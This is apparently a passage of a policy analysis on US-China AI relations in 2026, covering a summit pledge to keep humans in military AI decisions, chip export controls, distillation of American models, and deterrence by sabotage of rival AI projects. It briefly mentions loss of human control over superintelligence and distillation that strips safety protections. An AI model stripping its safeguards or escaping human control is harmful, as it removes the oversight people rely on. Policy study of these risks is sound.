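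Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should go ahead without a person involved. This would extend the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to other major uses of force. But no written statement from the talks includes the promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz reports that the administration hasn't explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

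The promise may also be hard to keep. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear rules specify which decisions people must make.

The American and Chinese accounts overlap less than the announcements suggest.

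| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the technology** | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | The official summary uses "AI" |
| **Purpose of the dialogue** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Incident channel** | Agreed | Agreed |
| **Testing before release** | On the expected agenda for November | Absent from the public summary |
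| **Military use** | A person must take part in any major operation | AI must stay under human control, with no specific military limits |

Both governments confirm the dialogue and the channel. The only source for the two more ambitious items is Bessent, who had reason to present the trip as a success. The Chinese wording is also broad. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi wanted the countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi had proposed in September that they jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Taken literally, keeping AI under human control could imply a great deal of restraint, but China has not published any resulting limits on its own laboratories.

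The dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting and was scheduled for later. The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網) said that the two sides had confirmed the next session for 27 November and were still working out the agenda and attendees. It is not clear whether that session took place, and no result from it is known.

### Export controls, copying and espionage

Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions. The new rule put processor exports to several countries under closer scrutiny and made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue.

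The most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. The United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting AI technology. The declaration covers items that would give an adversary a substantial military or intelligence advantage, according to the Hong Kong report *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (經濟通, 2026). Beijing objected to exclusive "small circles" in AI.

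Export controls are a peacetime form of denial. Like sabotage, they slow a rival's project, but they are public, reversible and within a government's ordinary powers. In MAIM the trailing state stops the leader from reaching superintelligence, whereas here the leader is restricting the trailing state's access to computing power. China can retaliate by withholding minerals that American industry needs. After the new rule, its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. Restoring the ban would hurt the United States, but reviving China's controls on rare earths as well could end the trade truce, which also protects China.

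China also keeps up by copying American models. In April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil the models and of stripping out safety protections in the process. It didn't accuse the Chinese government of endorsing this, and a company's decision to copy a model to save money is weak evidence of what Beijing would do to prevent an American superintelligence.

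Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November over a relationship with a Chinese executive whom American intelligence suspects of spying, and the government was investigating possible chip smuggling. Trump played down the allegations of espionage and smuggling and said he had not raised them with Xi.

In the published accounts of these talks, neither government accuses the other of sabotaging a frontier AI project. Bessent said that Chinese models were behind AI-based cyberattacks, but he cited this as a reason for American laboratories to stay ahead and did not say that anyone had attacked the laboratories themselves. The lack of an accusation is only weak evidence that no sabotage occurred, because a victim may mistake covert sabotage for an ordinary fault, or recognise it and keep quiet.

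If American controls work, they could make sabotage more attractive. They are meant to widen the American lead by closing off China's easier ways of keeping up, such as renting chips abroad or copying finished models. But this also leaves China with fewer options short of sabotage if it ever decides that the lead has become intolerable.

### Whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence

Much of the evidence suggests that China has been pursuing wider use of AI rather than AGI. Scott Kennedy, who studies the Chinese economy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Los Angeles Times that the United States is focused on AGI while China wants to spread AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of its economy. The newspaper also reported that most insiders think Beijing's guidance to Chinese companies reflects its real aims. Sullivan believes Chinese officials are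 less convinced than Americans that AGI is coming and will transform everything. That would explain why they found the warnings in Geneva abstract.

Others suspect that China would race if it could. Remler doubts that its officials are as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of the risks, as they claim. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because its leaders chose to be. Chinese AI companies are also short of money. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace compared OpenAI's valuation of nearly $800 billion with about $20 billion for leading Chinese AI companies that had gone public. He said some Americans find it hard to believe that China isn't pursuing AGI, and wonder whether it has a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

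It is hard to tell from outside whether a country can't race or doesn't want to, but China's response to the H200 offers a clue. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of these chips because China is building its own industry, which he thinks is many years behind. A government that expected superintelligence within a year or two would probably buy every good chip it could get. Passing them up makes more sense if Beijing expects a long competition and wants to stop depending on American suppliers. This is evidence against the idea that Beijing sees a decisive moment approaching, but it may still intend to win eventually. Bessent also has a reason to favor this explanation, because it suggests that licensed sales do little harm.

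American negotiators also fear a trap. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern of Beijing winning easier terms by pleading that it is behind, and cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization as an agreement that Washington came to regret. China's weakness therefore does little to reassure them, even when it is real. Limits on AGI would mainly restrict the United States if China isn't seeking AGI. If China is seeking it, Beijing would have to admit that before anyone could verify that it had stopped.

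### Washington's refusal to slow down

The American position is easier to establish because officials state it openly. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said after Shenzhen, and argued that American laboratories at the frontier were the best defence against Chinese models. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026). In September White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At Shenzhen Trump warned that AI regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

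After the summit, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. That might allow shared testing standards, but it seems to rule out the kind of halt that Scher and colleagues propose, which would cost the industry an enormous amount. Warnings from inside the industry have not changed his position. Alexandr Wang, who helped to write the sabotage proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November saying it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly superior intelligence.

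### Why alarm led to talks and not to limits

The sequence of events suggests that frightening demonstrations can lead rivals to negotiate. Officials linked the revival of the hotline idea to Mythos, and the agreement followed a summer of incidents. But alarm probably explains why AI was on the agenda better than it explains why the meetings went well. Trump and Xi were going to meet three times in 2026 anyway, and China had a strong commercial reason to be agreeable. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in November that Beijing needed to stop a spiral of new export controls and saw Trump as its best hope of doing so. Agreeing to an AI dialogue was an easy way for China to keep him friendly.

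The talks may also have been possible because neither side thought the race was nearly over. Chan told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve discussions. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. He thought the September results might already be near the limit of what the relationship allowed. These beliefs make a modest agreement easier, because a confident leader doesn't fear losing the race by agreeing to a hotline, and a rival that expects to catch up has no need to risk an attack. But they also leave each side little reason to accept serious limits. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

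Neither government has publicly treated the other as about to win. Trump says the United States is leading "by a lot", and Bessent describes China's chip industry as years behind. Chinese officials have protested about chips and exclusive groups, but their summaries of the summits describe AI as a subject for cooperation. After the September meeting, the foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In Shenzhen the two governments were also trying to arrange tariff cuts on $30 billion of each other's goods, which neither would be likely to spend a summit on if it thought the other was months from a decisive advantage.
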